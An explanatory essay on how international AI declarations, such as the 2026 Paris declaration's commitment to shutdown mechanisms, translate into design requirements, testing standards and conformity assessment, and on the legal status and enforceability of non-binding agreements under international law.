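# Design requirements and testing standards for AI in non-binding international agreements

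## Design requirements, testing standards and non-binding agreements

Governments have begun to sign international declarations on how companies should build and test advanced AI. Most are non-binding agreements, written texts in which states record commitments without creating rights or obligations under international law. For example, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November 2026. The Dutch government published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), and the French presidency published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). A developer is any company or other body that trains AI models, and frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In the declaration, developers of frontier models commit to "implement fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations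 within their control".

The sentence is hard to object to, but compliance with it is hard to check as it stands. The drafters set no threshold of computing power or ability for a frontier model, so a company with a middling model can decide for itself whether the sentence applies. The words "within their control" narrow the range of models further, because a developer can stop a model on its own servers but not a copy that someone else has downloaded. The drafters gave "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns" as examples, which might let a company comply by only limiting a model's use. They named no test, so a reader cannot tell how quickly the stop has to work or whether it has to withstand an intruder who wants the model to keep running. They also set no deadline and gave nobody the job of checking compliance. Developers agree elsewhere in the text to support outside evaluation of their models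 where appropriate, but no provision calls for evaluators to check the ability to stop a model.

A checkable version would be longer and duller. It might run like this: from 1 July 2027, any developer that has trained a model with more than a stated amount of computation must be able to stop every copy on hardware it owns or rents, within ten minutes of an order. Twice a year a government institute gives that order without warning, follows a published script to time the result, and announces whether the company passed. (The figures are only an illustration.)

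Each part of that imaginary rule has a name. The duty to have a working stop mechanism is a *design requirement*, a rule about how developers must build a system or what features it must have. The duty to go through the drill is a *testing requirement*, a rule that a stated party must test a system at a stated time. The script is a *testing standard*, an agreed method for running, scoring and reporting a test so that people can compare the results. When the institute checks the company against the script and announces a pass, it carries out a *conformity assessment*, a procedure for checking and stating that a product or process meets a standard.

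Governments can require a test without agreeing on how to run it, which leaves each developer to choose its own method. They can also agree on a good testing method that nobody is required to use.

Older industries have testing standards that leave very little to interpretation. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024), an article for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes the European Commission's specification for medical tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV. The specification sets how many experiments the manufacturer has to run, whether laypeople or experts administer the test, which metrics they record, and what thresholds the product has to exceed.

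### Three ways to write a rule

Rule-makers can use three kinds of rule. A *prescriptive* rule specifies the product's design. A *performance* rule sets a level that the product has to reach and lets the maker decide how to reach it. A *management-based* rule requires the maker to run a process, such as assessing risks and keeping records, and leaves much of the rest to the maker's judgement. The three kinds differ a good deal in what it takes to check compliance.

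IEEE 7001-2021, a transparency standard from the engineers' professional body IEEE, includes prescriptive rules for AI. One requirement, as Pouget and Zuhdi describe it, is a function that lets users request a brief, immediate explanation of what the system has just done. An inspector with a working copy of the product can easily check for this function by pressing the button and seeing whether an explanation appears. Judging whether the explanation is any good is harder, because AI researchers still disagree about what makes one effective. Prescriptive rules work best when the cause of a harm is well understood. For example, a surgical instrument with rounded edges has no sharp points to puncture tissue, and an inspector can see whether the edges are round. The link between a feature and safety is much looser for a large AI model. A stop button in one control room, for instance, is little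 evidence that copies running in another data centre can be stopped.

Pouget and Zuhdi also sketch a possible performance rule for software that evaluates job applicants. If scores consistently differed by 20 percent between groups of different gender, race or age, the developer would have to investigate further. For software that decides who gets medical care, the threshold might be much lower. Such a rule lets the developer build the system however it likes, but whoever checks compliance needs access to the system, data on enough people from each group, someone who can do the statistics, and a new test whenever the developer retrains the model.

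Someone also has to set the thresholds. Pouget and Zuhdi report that standard setters at the two main European standards bodies are reluctant to do this for risks to fundamental rights, because they regard interpreting laws as beyond both their competence and their mandate. Consumer and civil rights groups agree that such decisions belong in the democratic process.

Most machine learning systems are also harder to test than traditional software, where engineers can check each component against its specification and then check the combination. Pouget and Zuhdi liken these systems to the human body. Nobody designed their inner workings by hand, so assessors have to rely on intensive testing of behaviour, which covers only the situations somebody thought to try. The driverless-car companies Waymo and Cruise had logged over a million miles of evaluation when Pouget and Zuhdi were writing, and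 unacceptable accidents still happened. A pass on a performance test is probably the most informative result an outsider can get, but it is evidence only about the conditions of the test.

Risk management is the standard example of a management-based rule, and the EU AI Act, which is binding, includes a risk management requirement. The company lists the ways its product could do harm, including through misuse. It rates each for severity and likelihood, places the ratings on a grid, usually three by three or five by five, and compares the result with its own policy on which risks it will accept. It then reduces the risks that are too high, documents the process, and keeps monitoring the product after it goes on sale. An auditor can check most of this by reading files and interviewing staff, without running the model. The audit therefore needs little equipment or laboratory time, but it still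 takes skilled people, and most of their evidence comes from the company under audit.

A company can follow the process and still accept too much risk. Pouget and Zuhdi looked at two international risk management standards, ISO 31000 and the AI-specific ISO/IEC 23894, and at the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Companies that follow any of the three are supposed to document the consequences of risks and decide what level is acceptable, but none gives meaningful guidance on how to do so for fundamental rights. Two developers could therefore set very different risk tolerances and both fully comply with the same standard.

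In practice, safety engineers mix these forms. IEC 61508, the international standard on the functional safety of electronic systems, assigns one of four "safety integrity levels" based on how bad a failure would be, and lists measures for each level. Its 2010 part on software recommends against any use of AI in safety-critical systems because AI systems are so difficult to check piece by piece. This difficulty partly explains why AI standards tend to emphasize governance processes and transparency and remain vague about technical specifications.

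### From principle to conformity assessment

Turning a principle in a declaration into a checked product takes several steps, usually carried out by different people. For example, a declaration might say that humans should stay in charge of AI systems. Legislators turn that principle into a legal requirement, as in the AI Act, which requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. This is still too vague for an engineer, who needs to know what the overseer should see on the screen and how fast an override has to act.

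Those details belong in a technical standard, a published specification that people can follow and check products against. A standard is voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it. The last step is conformity assessment, which checks whether a product meets the standard. The assessor may be an outside body or the developer itself, so a buyer cannot tell from the claim that a product "conforms" whether anyone independent has examined it.

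Several organisations write the standards:

- The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work at world level and publish many AI standards jointly, under the prefix ISO/IEC.
- The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC do the same work for Europe. Companies that follow the standards they adopt for the AI Act enjoy a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities assume they meet the matching requirements of the law.
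- NIST is an agency of the US government, and its AI framework is voluntary.

Some standards only define terms. ISO/IEC 22989 covers AI concepts and terminology, and *Compliance of products with embedded artificial intelligence*, a regulatory text in the ETO AGORA collection, draws on it for its definitions. Such standards are useful because a rule on "frontier models", for example, is only as clear as its definition of the term.

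Pouget and Zuhdi describe standards organisations as industry-led. A developer that has signed no declaration may therefore still help set the details that determine what a declaration means in practice.

In early 2024, AI standards were still weak. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre had assessed eight promising ones and rated all of them middling or poor for maturity and level of detail. It expected trouble in assessing compliance with almost every one. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights had complained that people who write about AI keep calling for "high quality data" without defining it. CEN and CENELEC want the measures in a standard to be "objectively verifiable", and few AI standards came close. ISO and IEC had announced work on AI in safety-related functions, but as a technical specification, which they use as a forerunner of a full standard when much remains uncertain.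 Committees have continued working since then, so these findings may not reflect the current state of the standards.

The steps depend on one another. An assessor has little to assess against until someone writes the standard, and a developer can ignore the standard unless a law, contract or promise calls for it. The Paris sentence on shutdown comes early in this sequence. It is slightly more specific than a principle but much too general for an inspector to use in a data centre.

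### States sign, developers build

A bilateral agreement has two sides. The EU usually counts as one side, although it has 27 member states. A plurilateral agreement is among more than two states but far from all of them. States that join a non-binding agreement are called participants rather than parties, the term for states bound by a treaty.

The central difficulty with either form is that governments sign agreements about systems that companies build. A government can make promises about its own conduct, such as funding a testing institute, sharing what it learns with other governments, or putting a bill before its parliament. It has little control over how a private laboratory trains a model until a law, a contract or the laboratory's own promise covers the matter, and even less if the laboratory is in a country that did not take part. Having companies sign too, as in Paris, helps only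 with those that do, and neither Google nor Meta is on the Paris list.

A design requirement in an agreement between states can fail in two ways. The government may do nothing after signing, or it may act but the developer may not comply. This section distinguishes three terms. *Follow-through* is what signatories do to carry out an agreement after signing it. *Verification* is a check by someone other than the promisor on whether the promisor has kept a commitment, so a developer's assessment of its own product is a conformity assessment but not verification. *Enforcement* is a penalty that others impose on a signatory for breaking a commitment.

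The partnership between Canada and the EU is a fair example of what governments promise one another when they commit only to things they control. In March 2023, EU ministers authorised the Commission to negotiate it as a "non-binding instrument" (Council of the European Union, 2023). The resulting *Canada – European Union Digital Partnership*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), is a framework for voluntary cooperation that creates no legal rights or obligations, and each side pays its own costs. On AI, the two sides plan to compare their regulations, exchange information about the risks of large models, and work towards common positions in international standards bodies. They also plan to explore mutual recognition of conformity assessment, under which each side would accept the results of assessments done in the other.

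Canada and the European Union launched the partnership in November 2023. When ministers held the first meeting of its council in Montréal in December 2025, they planned to "launch exploratory talks towards the potential future mutual recognition" of assessment results for products that contain AI, according to the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership Council* (2025). After two years, the work was still exploratory. The aim is sensible, since governments decide which certificates their own authorities accept, and a company that could pass one assessment for both markets would save money. The ministers also wanted the Standards Council of Canada to keep exchanging information with CEN and CENELEC on AI standards. These plans concern standards and assessment, at the lower end of the chain, and the ministers did not ask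 developers to add a feature or run a test.

### When a database says "design requirement"

Digital Policy Alert, a public database of policy changes affecting the digital economy, can be used to count the international agreements that contain design requirements. An independent team has run it since 2021 and covers more than 50 jurisdictions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Our Story*. Its users include international organisations and regulators. The database files two joint statements from the EU-India Trade and Technology Council, a forum for ministers from both sides, under the instrument "Design requirement", which is part of the policy area "Design and testing standards". The statements date from February 2023 and February 2025, and the entry lists 28 countries as implementers: India and every EU member state.

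The Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement on the establishment of the EU-India Trade and Technology Council* (2023), the text that the EU's member governments received, sets up the forum with three working groups and attaches terms of reference. AI appears in one item of a list of possible topics, between 5G/6G and high-performance computing, with a note that the group could absorb an existing EU-India task force on AI. The same group could discuss standards and certification for emerging technologies, which is the closest the statement comes to design requirements or testing standards for AI. It has no passage on algorithm design, although Digital Policy Alert's database entry is titled *Adopted EU-India Trade and Technology Council including algorithm design and technical standards*.

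The 2025 statement, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) as *Joint statement on the second meeting of the EU-India Trade and Technology Council*, has a full paragraph on AI. In it, both sides repeat their commitment to safe, trustworthy and human-centric AI. The European AI Office and the India AI Mission agree to exchange information on open research questions, cooperate more on large language models, and jointly develop tools and frameworks for responsible AI. These plans are for officials and researchers, and they don't require developers to build AI in a particular way or anyone to test a model.

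The same document comes much closer to real testing standards on electric cars, where it names a product and a kind of test. Indian experts had trained at a Commission laboratory in Italy on vehicle interoperability and electromagnetic interference, and the two sides had held a workshop on standards and testing for chargers. They now agreed only to explore common charging standards, including research towards harmonised tests.

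So neither statement sets a design requirement, but both contain a checkable commitment about when the council will meet. The 2023 terms of reference provide for a meeting at least once a year. The first took place in May 2023 and the second in February 2025, with only a virtual stock-taking session in between. At the second, the co-chairs agreed to hold the third within a year. India's Ministry of External Affairs, in *India European Union July 2026* (2026), dates the third meeting to 15 July 2026, about four and a half months late. The terms of reference set no consequence for meeting late. Digital Policy Alert's *EU-India adopted a joint statement following Trade and Technology Council third meeting* also classifies the statement from that meeting under "Design requirement".

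Digital Policy Alert did not label the EU-India entries by mistake, since it gives the same label to the Canada-EU partnership, a decision to start talks (*European Union and Canada agreed to open negotiations on a Digital Trade Agreement*) and a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI (*Norway declaration to join coalition for sustainable AI*). It classifies the Seoul Declaration, a plurilateral text from May 2024, as a "Design requirement" on one page and as "Artificial Intelligence authority governance" on another (*Signed Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI*).

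The "Design requirement" label seems to work as a subject heading and is useful for finding documents. But a researcher who counted the entries as evidence that states are converging on design rules would be counting working groups and plans for negotiations, and would credit each of the 27 EU states with a requirement that does not exist. The heading also covers both binding and non-binding texts. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law Framework Convention* concerns a Council of Europe treaty, but it is listed under "Design requirement" as a "bi- or plurilateral agreement", as are the EU-India statements. Digital Policy Alert has a filter for binding and non-binding policies, but users who don't apply it will find a treaty and the founding of a discussion forum under the same heading.

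## What international law says about a non-binding text

A treaty and a declaration can contain the same sentence about shutting down AI models, but only the treaty gives governments a legal duty to follow it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law", whatever its title. States must carry out in good faith the treaties they have joined, a rule called *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"). The rule does not cover non-binding agreements, and breaching one has no consequences under international law, as Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway explain in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023).

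International law governs a text if the states that made it meant to bind themselves, so applying the definition to an actual document requires working out what they meant. The title is weak evidence. "Memorandum of understanding" is a common name for a non-binding text. Yet in 2017 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, held that a memorandum between Kenya and Somalia was a treaty, partly because it had a clause on entry into force.

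To decide whether a text is binding, some lawyers ask what the governments intended. Others prefer an objective test based on the text's subject, wording and context, and set aside other evidence of intent. According to Bradley and colleagues, the two tests usually give the same answer. Governments still disagree about particular texts. In the 1990s the United States considered certain defence memoranda binding, while Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom regarded them as political commitments. The United States treated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as non-binding, while Iran insisted that it was binding.

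### Signals in the wording

Careful drafters leave clues. British officials use something close to a parallel vocabulary for texts that they don't want to be treaties:

| Usual in a treaty | Usual in a British non-binding text |
|---|---|
| shall | will |
| agree, undertake | decide, intend |
| Parties | Participants |
| Article | paragraph |
| enters into force | comes into effect |

The US State Department also advises negotiators to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake" in non-binding texts, and suggests "should", "intend to" or "expect to" instead. Unlike British practice, it advises against "will" too. American officials often ignore this advice. Bradley and colleagues found "will" in 84 percent of the US joint statements they collected and "agreement" in 46 percent. The word "will" in an AI declaration is therefore poor evidence of whether the text is meant to be binding, at least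 if Americans helped to write it.

A treaty can contain commitments that are not legally binding, and a single word can still matter when negotiators choose it deliberately. The Paris Agreement on climate change is a treaty, but its drafters wrote that developed countries "should" take the lead with economy-wide emission targets. The Obama administration did not expect Congress to approve binding targets, and it relied on that word to treat the commitment as non-binding.

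Registration is another clue to whether a text is binding. The UN Charter requires member states to register their treaties with the UN Secretariat, and a state can't rely on an unregistered treaty before a UN body. A government that registers a text presumably thinks it is a treaty. Failure to register is weaker evidence that a text is non-binding, since officials may neglect the paperwork.

### How judges have read disputed texts

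The ICJ considered these clues in an early case, *Aegean Sea*. In May 1975 the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey met in Brussels and gave the press a joint communiqué, which neither had signed. It recorded their decision that the Court should resolve their dispute over the continental shelf. Greece then brought the case alone. In 1978 the Court accepted that a communiqué could be a binding agreement, because no rule prevents it. But it concluded from this communiqué's terms and circumstances that the prime ministers had not committed themselves to let one side sue without the other.

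Bahrain lost a similar argument at the ICJ in 1994. Its foreign minister had signed minutes of talks in Doha with his Qatari and Saudi counterparts in December 1990. The minutes allowed the ICJ to receive a territorial dispute between Bahrain and Qatar if Saudi mediation had not settled it by the following May. After Qatar went to the Court, the Bahraini minister said he had meant only to record a political understanding. The Court held that the minutes were an international agreement because they listed commitments the governments had accepted. Having signed such a text, the minister could not rely on what he had privately intended. Qatar had waited about six months to register the minutes, but the Court held that the delay did not affect their validity.

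The text closest to an AI declaration came before an arbitral tribunal in the Philippines' case against China over the South China Sea. China and the ten members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, had signed a Declaration on the Conduct of Parties in 2002. It looked somewhat like a treaty, with numbered provisions, states described as "Parties", and an undertaking to settle disputes through negotiation. China argued that this undertaking barred the Philippines from suing. In 2015 the tribunal ruled that the declaration was a political document. Many of its provisions only reaffirmed existing duties or allowed the states to explore cooperation, and Chinese officials had described the planned text as political rather than legal.

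A May 2026 ruling shows how far judges may look beyond a document's text. The United Kingdom and Rwanda began an asylum partnership in 2022 with an expressly non-binding memorandum, which they replaced with a treaty the next year. After a change of government, the UK asked Rwanda in November 2024 to forgo two payments of £50 million, and Rwanda's foreign ministry replied that the arrangements were "acceptable". Rwanda later claimed the money. The tribunal had to decide whether this exchange of notes had amended the countries' finance agreement.

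According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award* (2026), the notes alone were not enough to show whether the exchange was binding. The British had written that it "will place on record the understanding of our two Governments", but Rwanda's reply did not repeat the formula or give a date of effect. Even that formula might not have settled much, since the British had used nearly the same words in 2022 for finance notes under the non-binding memorandum. The tribunal therefore turned to emails, drafts and internal notes of a telephone call between ministers. Rwanda's note of the call described the planned British text, once approved, as "legally binding for both parties". Rwandan officials had also proposed wording under which the payments would stop.

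Two of the three arbitrators found that Rwanda had agreed to give up the money, according to Arab News' *Britain will not have to pay Rwanda millions over asylum deal* (2026). The third dissented. In Zawya's *Rwanda accepts Hague ruling after losing 134mln UK asylum deal claim*, a Rwandan government spokesperson cited his opinion as evidence that the exchange was open to different legal conclusions.

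Under these cases, governments could create an AI treaty by accident, but this is unlikely because most AI declarations contain loosely worded commitments and governments tend to present them as political. A precise promise with a deadline would be easier to mistake for a legal obligation. A government that wants precision without a legal duty can reduce that risk by stating that the text is not binding and keeping its emails consistent with that statement.

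### The International Law Commission's draft conclusions

Members of the International Law Commission disagreed about whether such a statement settles the matter. The Commission is a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly created to help develop and codify international law. It took up non-binding agreements in 2023. On 5 June 2026 it provisionally adopted five draft conclusions, according to its *Daily Bulletin* (2026).

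The Commission's special rapporteur, Mathias Forteau, had proposed that an express statement by all the parties should be "sufficient" to identify their intention. The Commission changed this to "normally sufficient" in draft conclusion 5. The chair of its drafting committee, Fife, explained in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (2026) that other provisions might contradict the statement, for example if a text has both a non-binding clause and a procedure for settling legal disputes. Santalova adds in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* that some members didn't want such a clause to give participants carte blanche, especially as people without legal training often draft these texts.

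One member, Oyarzábal (2026), opposed such a qualifier in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the Second and Third Reports*. He saw no reason to doubt an intention that the parties had stated outright, and thought that considering other evidence would undermine the priority of express intent. His concern is reasonable, because governments use these clauses to get certainty when they sign. But the qualifier should rarely make a difference if the drafters keep the rest of the text consistent with the clause. Members also noted that the absence of a clause should not be taken to mean that an agreement is binding.

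Under the general test in draft conclusion 4, whether an agreement binds depends on the participants' intention, which they may state expressly. If they don't, lawyers can look for it in other elements, assessed together and case by case. The committee changed "any intention" to "an intention" to emphasise that the intention must be common to the participants, so one government's private belief that it is signing a treaty is not enough. The Commission has not yet listed the other elements. Forteau is due to propose a list in 2027, and Oyarzábal complained about the slow pace.

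Draft conclusion 3 defines a non-binding agreement as a written agreement that "as such" creates no rights or obligations, and has no other binding effects, under international law. The definition covers agreements between states, between states and international organisations, and between international organisations.

The words "as such" allow for indirect effects. A non-binding text may help a court interpret a treaty, contribute to the practice from which customary law develops, or prepare the way for a later treaty. For example, if a treaty required "appropriate" testing of AI and its parties later issued a declaration on what they considered appropriate, a tribunal might use the declaration to interpret the treaty. The words "under international law" allow for effects in national law. Participants also can't use a non-binding text to escape their other legal duties.

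Some texts combine binding and non-binding provisions. Santalova mentions two regional codes of conduct on maritime security, the Yaoundé Code and the Jeddah Amendment to the Djibouti Code, each of which is expressly non-binding except for one provision. Forteau had written that a binding provision automatically turns an agreement into a treaty, but after members raised these examples he promised to address such exceptional cases in the commentary. A declaration on AI might use the same technique, with governments binding themselves only to notify one another of serious incidents and leaving most of the text non-binding.

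The draft conclusions are also non-binding, and governments have been wary of them. About 50 delegations commented on the topic at the UN in October 2024, according to Forteau's *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (2025). They generally wanted clarification without loss of flexibility. Israel opposed conclusions, guidelines and recommendations, and preferred a plain report.

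### When companies sign too

The Commission left private entities out of its work. Its list of the state bodies whose agreements count included government organs, territorial units and agencies, which covers ministries and cities. According to Fife, the drafting committee dropped the phrase "other entities" because readers might take it to include private ones. A memorandum between two government AI institutes could therefore fall under the definition, but a company's promise to a government does not.

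The Paris declaration is therefore probably best read as two sets of promises: a political agreement among the governments, and pledges by companies that the law of treaties doesn't cover. The draft conclusions are a guide only to the governments' part.

Stronger wording would not turn the companies' pledges into treaty obligations. In the *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co.* case of 1952, the United Kingdom argued that an oil concession between Iran and a British company was also a treaty between the two states. The ICJ held that it was only a contract between a government and a foreign corporation, even though the British government had taken up the company's cause and the League of Nations had been involved in the negotiations. Such contracts usually depend on national law, as does any legal force that a developer's public pledge may have.

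A treaty can affect developers indirectly by requiring each government to regulate the companies in its territory. A government that fails to pass or apply the necessary laws is then answerable to the other parties. Without such a duty, a state is not normally responsible for a private company's broken promise, even if the company's executives and the state's ministers signed the same document.

### What a breach allows

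Suppose two governments promise each other that developers in their countries will submit frontier models for testing before release, and one government then knowingly lets an untested model onto the market.

If the promise is in a treaty, the second government can demand that the first stop the breach and make reparation, which may include compensation. It can sue if both have accepted the authority of a court or tribunal. If the breach is serious enough, it may suspend or end the treaty. It may also take *countermeasures*, acts that would normally be unlawful but are permitted as a response to another state's unlawful act, such as withholding technical assistance that it owes the first government under a different treaty. It may not use force, and it must normally call on the other side to comply and offer to negotiate first, keep its response proportionate, and stop once the breach has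 ended and the other side has made reparation.

If the promise is in a non-binding text, the second government can respond only with *retorsion*, which means unfriendly acts that are lawful anyway. It could stop sharing its own test results, cancel a ministerial visit or leave the other country off the guest list for the next summit. The broken promise gives it no new legal powers, though it may make a hostile response look fairer to other governments. The offender also loses trust, which matters more if it expects to need the same partners again.

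In practice, binding and non-binding agreements differ less than their legal status suggests. Many treaties give no court the power to hear a dispute, and governments may decide that countermeasures would hurt them too. Bradley and colleagues observe that compliance with both kinds of agreement often depends on self-interest, reciprocity, reputation and informal sanctions. They still find that binding agreements tend to create obligations that are harder to abandon. International law also limits how a state may withdraw from a treaty, but not how it may withdraw from a non-binding text.

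### Can a political promise bind after all?

Lawyers sometimes argue that a state can become bound without a treaty. The best-known support is the ICJ's 1974 judgment in the *Nuclear Tests* cases. Australia and New Zealand had sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president and his ministers said publicly that the 1974 series of atmospheric tests would be the last. The Court held that these statements bound France. A state can take on an obligation by a public declaration if it intends to be bound, even when nobody accepts the promise or gives anything in return, because other states are entitled to rely on it in good faith.

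In principle, a president could also bind a country at an AI summit by promising that no untested model will leave its laboratories. But the Court also called for a restrictive reading of statements that limit a state's freedom of action, and a government that has just signed an expressly non-binding text can easily argue that it did not intend to bind itself. A later case makes it even harder to treat such a promise as binding. In 1986 an ICJ chamber declined to treat a remark by Mali's head of state as binding in a border dispute with Burkina Faso, partly because the two countries could have made an ordinary agreement instead. Governments that negotiate an AI declaration have much the same option.

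A different argument relies on *estoppel*, which prevents a state from going back on a clear representation after another state has relied on it to its detriment. For example, a government might close its own AI testing laboratory because another has promised to share results. Some scholars think estoppel could make a non-binding commitment enforceable, but Bradley and colleagues note that national practice has not established this.

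Bolivia tried several of these arguments against Chile in a case that the ICJ decided in 2018. It claimed that decades of Chilean statements and exchanges obliged Chile to negotiate over Bolivian access to the Pacific. The Court rejected the claim. It found that Bolivia had not shown that it had relied on Chile's statements to its detriment, as estoppel requires, and it declined to find a general rule of international law that protects "legitimate expectations". Forteau cites the case as an example of judges taking care to preserve the role of agreements they considered non-binding. Commission members were similarly cautious in 2026 about both estoppel and good faith. A government that tried to enforce an AI declaration through either doctrine would be unlikely to succeed.

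### Why governments choose the weaker form

The best evidence on how often states use non-binding agreements, and why, comes from the United States. Bradley and colleagues built two databases with more than 3,000 non-binding agreements from about three decades. One has over 800 joint statements and communiqués from the White House and the State Department. The other has more formal agreements, which they collected from public sources and through freedom-of-information requests to 23 federal agencies and departments. They also interviewed US officials and surveyed experts and officials from more than a dozen countries.

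Researchers conclude that non-binding agreements are increasingly the dominant form of international agreement. Binding ones have become rarer in US practice. President Clinton sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year, and President Obama sent about five. Executive agreements, which are binding but don't go through the Senate's treaty procedure, fell from an average of 257 a year under Clinton to 148 under Obama. Databases of international agreements can't show the full shift, because many non-binding texts are unpublished or too informal to collect.

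Some joint statements only record shared values, while others contain concrete, measurable pledges and arrangements for follow-up meetings. For this reason, Bradley and colleagues distinguish "non-binding" from "soft law", a looser term that often also covers vague or shallow commitments. A text's legal status does not determine how precise or demanding it is, and even a treaty can be vague.

States choose non-binding agreements mainly because they are easy to make. A US president can make one on almost any subject without asking Congress. When a congressman asked why the Iran deal was not a treaty, Secretary of State John Kerry answered that "you can't pass a treaty anymore". An official at the Environmental Protection Agency said that the agency prefers non-binding texts because its funding might be cut. Antitrust officials use them to build trust with newer partners. Foreign agencies often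 ask for them too, because in many countries a ministry can't conclude a binding agreement on its own. Hathaway's *Nonbinding International Agreements* also lists secrecy, political sensitivity and fast-moving technology as reasons, the last of which applies to AI.

Officials choose a binding agreement when they worry that the other side might not deliver. The Federal Aviation Administration requires one for any transfer of money or staff, partly so that it can enforce reimbursement. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that her office generally prefers binding agreements for sharing information because they emphasize the commitment more. President Putin insisted on a binding arms reduction agreement after President George W. Bush proposed a non-binding one.

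The ease of signing a non-binding AI declaration is therefore weak evidence of how seriously a government takes it. The government may have chosen this form because it doubts the content, or because its parliament is slow to approve treaties.

### The American duty to report and publish

Until 2023 the US government did not have to tell Congress about its non-binding agreements or publish them. A law enacted in December 2022, in effect since September 2023, changed this for "qualifying non-binding instruments". An agreement qualifies if it "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on US foreign policy, or if the chair or the most senior minority member of either congressional foreign affairs committee asks for it in writing.

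According to Hathaway's summary of the rules, an agency that makes a qualifying agreement has 15 days to send it to the State Department. The executive branch must report new agreements to Congress every month and publish them online within 120 days after they take effect. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, audits compliance at least every three years.

The law has wide exemptions. It doesn't cover non-binding agreements that the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies make under their own authorities. It exempts classified information from publication and makes further exceptions for certain foreign assistance and for technical details that implement other agreements. Summit declarations on AI are public anyway, so the law would be more useful for less visible texts, such as a memorandum between two testing institutes on how to run an evaluation.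 But officials might decide that such a memorandum has no significant impact on foreign policy, and one between intelligence agencies on testing models for military risks would probably be exempt.

### A binding convention on AI

Governments can also write a treaty on AI, as they have through the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Its ministers asked for a binding text in June 2022. The Council adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law on 17 May 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert.

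States that join the convention must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must require testing, "where appropriate", before a system's first use and after significant changes. The convention does not specify who should do the testing, what method to use or what counts as a pass. Each state may either apply the obligations directly to private companies or address the risks those companies create by other means. The convention does not cover national defence or most research on systems that are not yet available for use, so a frontier model that a developer keeps in its own laboratory could fall outside the testing provision.

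The convention's enforcement provisions are modest. Each party must set up or designate a national mechanism to oversee compliance, and must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically afterwards. Parties that disagree about the convention must try to settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The convention creates no court or inspectorate with power over them. A party that ignored its duties would still be breaking international law, which could expose it to claims and countermeasures, but the words "where appropriate" would give it ample room to dispute whether it had done so.

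Only states that ratify the convention, or formally join it in another way, must carry it out. It enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council, have ratified it. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the first to sign, in September 2024. Signing alone obliges a state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but not to apply its provisions. Digital Policy Alert's entry lists the Council's entire membership as "implementers", so finding out whom the convention binds requires the list of ratifications kept by the Council's treaty office.

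## When theory expects unenforced promises to be kept

Governments keep many of their promises to one another, even when no court can enforce them. Most of the research on why is older than frontier AI, and much of it concerns treaties, but it still helps predict which parts of a non-binding AI declaration governments will carry out.

### Why governments settle for less than a treaty

The political scientist Charles Lipson concluded that treaties matter mainly because they put a government's reputation at stake. In *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991), he wrote that governments choose informal agreements for speed, secrecy and easier approval, but also to avoid such visible pledges and to keep the freedom to change or abandon the terms. Governments can still use informal agreements for grave matters, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to end the Cuban missile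 crisis.

Governments announce AI declarations at summits, so secrecy can't explain why these declarations are informal, but speed and easy revision might. They are also more visible than most informal texts, so breaking one could still damage a government's reputation. In the version of his article in Simmons and Steinberg's *International Law and International Relations* (2007), Lipson adds that the damage depends on how clear the promise was and whether others can see the breach.

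Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, argue that a softer agreement is sometimes the better solution, not just a failed treaty. A "hard" agreement is precise and legally binding, and gives a third party authority to interpret or apply it. Negotiators can soften each of these features separately, so a non-binding text can still give an institute the job of checking compliance.

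Negotiators can also trade an agreement's legal form, the substance of its commitments and its monitoring arrangements against one another. The legal scholar Kal Raustiala argued in 2005 that the three should be considered together. A government that accepts a non-binding text can ask for more demanding commitments in return, so the text may change behaviour more than the proposed treaty would have. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) takes the same view. By the same logic, a declaration that is non-binding, vague and unmonitored offers little to anyone who wanted more than a statement of principle.

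Guzman and Meyer find it odd that governments write down important promises and then declare them non-binding, since large companies seldom do this with a final agreement. The simplest of their four explanations is that some agreements only coordinate behaviour and need no enforcement.

Another explanation is that penalties between states are wasteful. When a court orders one company to pay damages, another company receives them, but no one receives the reputation a government loses. Suppose the chance of a breach is 20 percent under a declaration and 10 percent under a treaty, and that the two governments would lose 5 units through damaged reputation and retaliation if the declaration were breached, and 15 if the treaty were. The expected penalty is 1 unit for the declaration and 1.5 for the treaty. The treaty is worth the extra half unit only if a breach would do more than 5 units of other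 damage. This reasoning favours declarations for minor commitments and treaties for those whose breach could be disastrous.

Governments may also want rules that are easy to replace. A state sometimes breaks a rule to push its partners into changing it, and a soft agreement makes that easier. This flexibility is useful for AI testing, where a good method may soon be obsolete, but it also makes it easier for states to drop testing altogether. Guzman and Meyer's remaining explanation concerns rulings by international tribunals, which can influence how states read binding rules even when the rulings themselves aren't binding. It has little relevance to declarations that no tribunal oversees.

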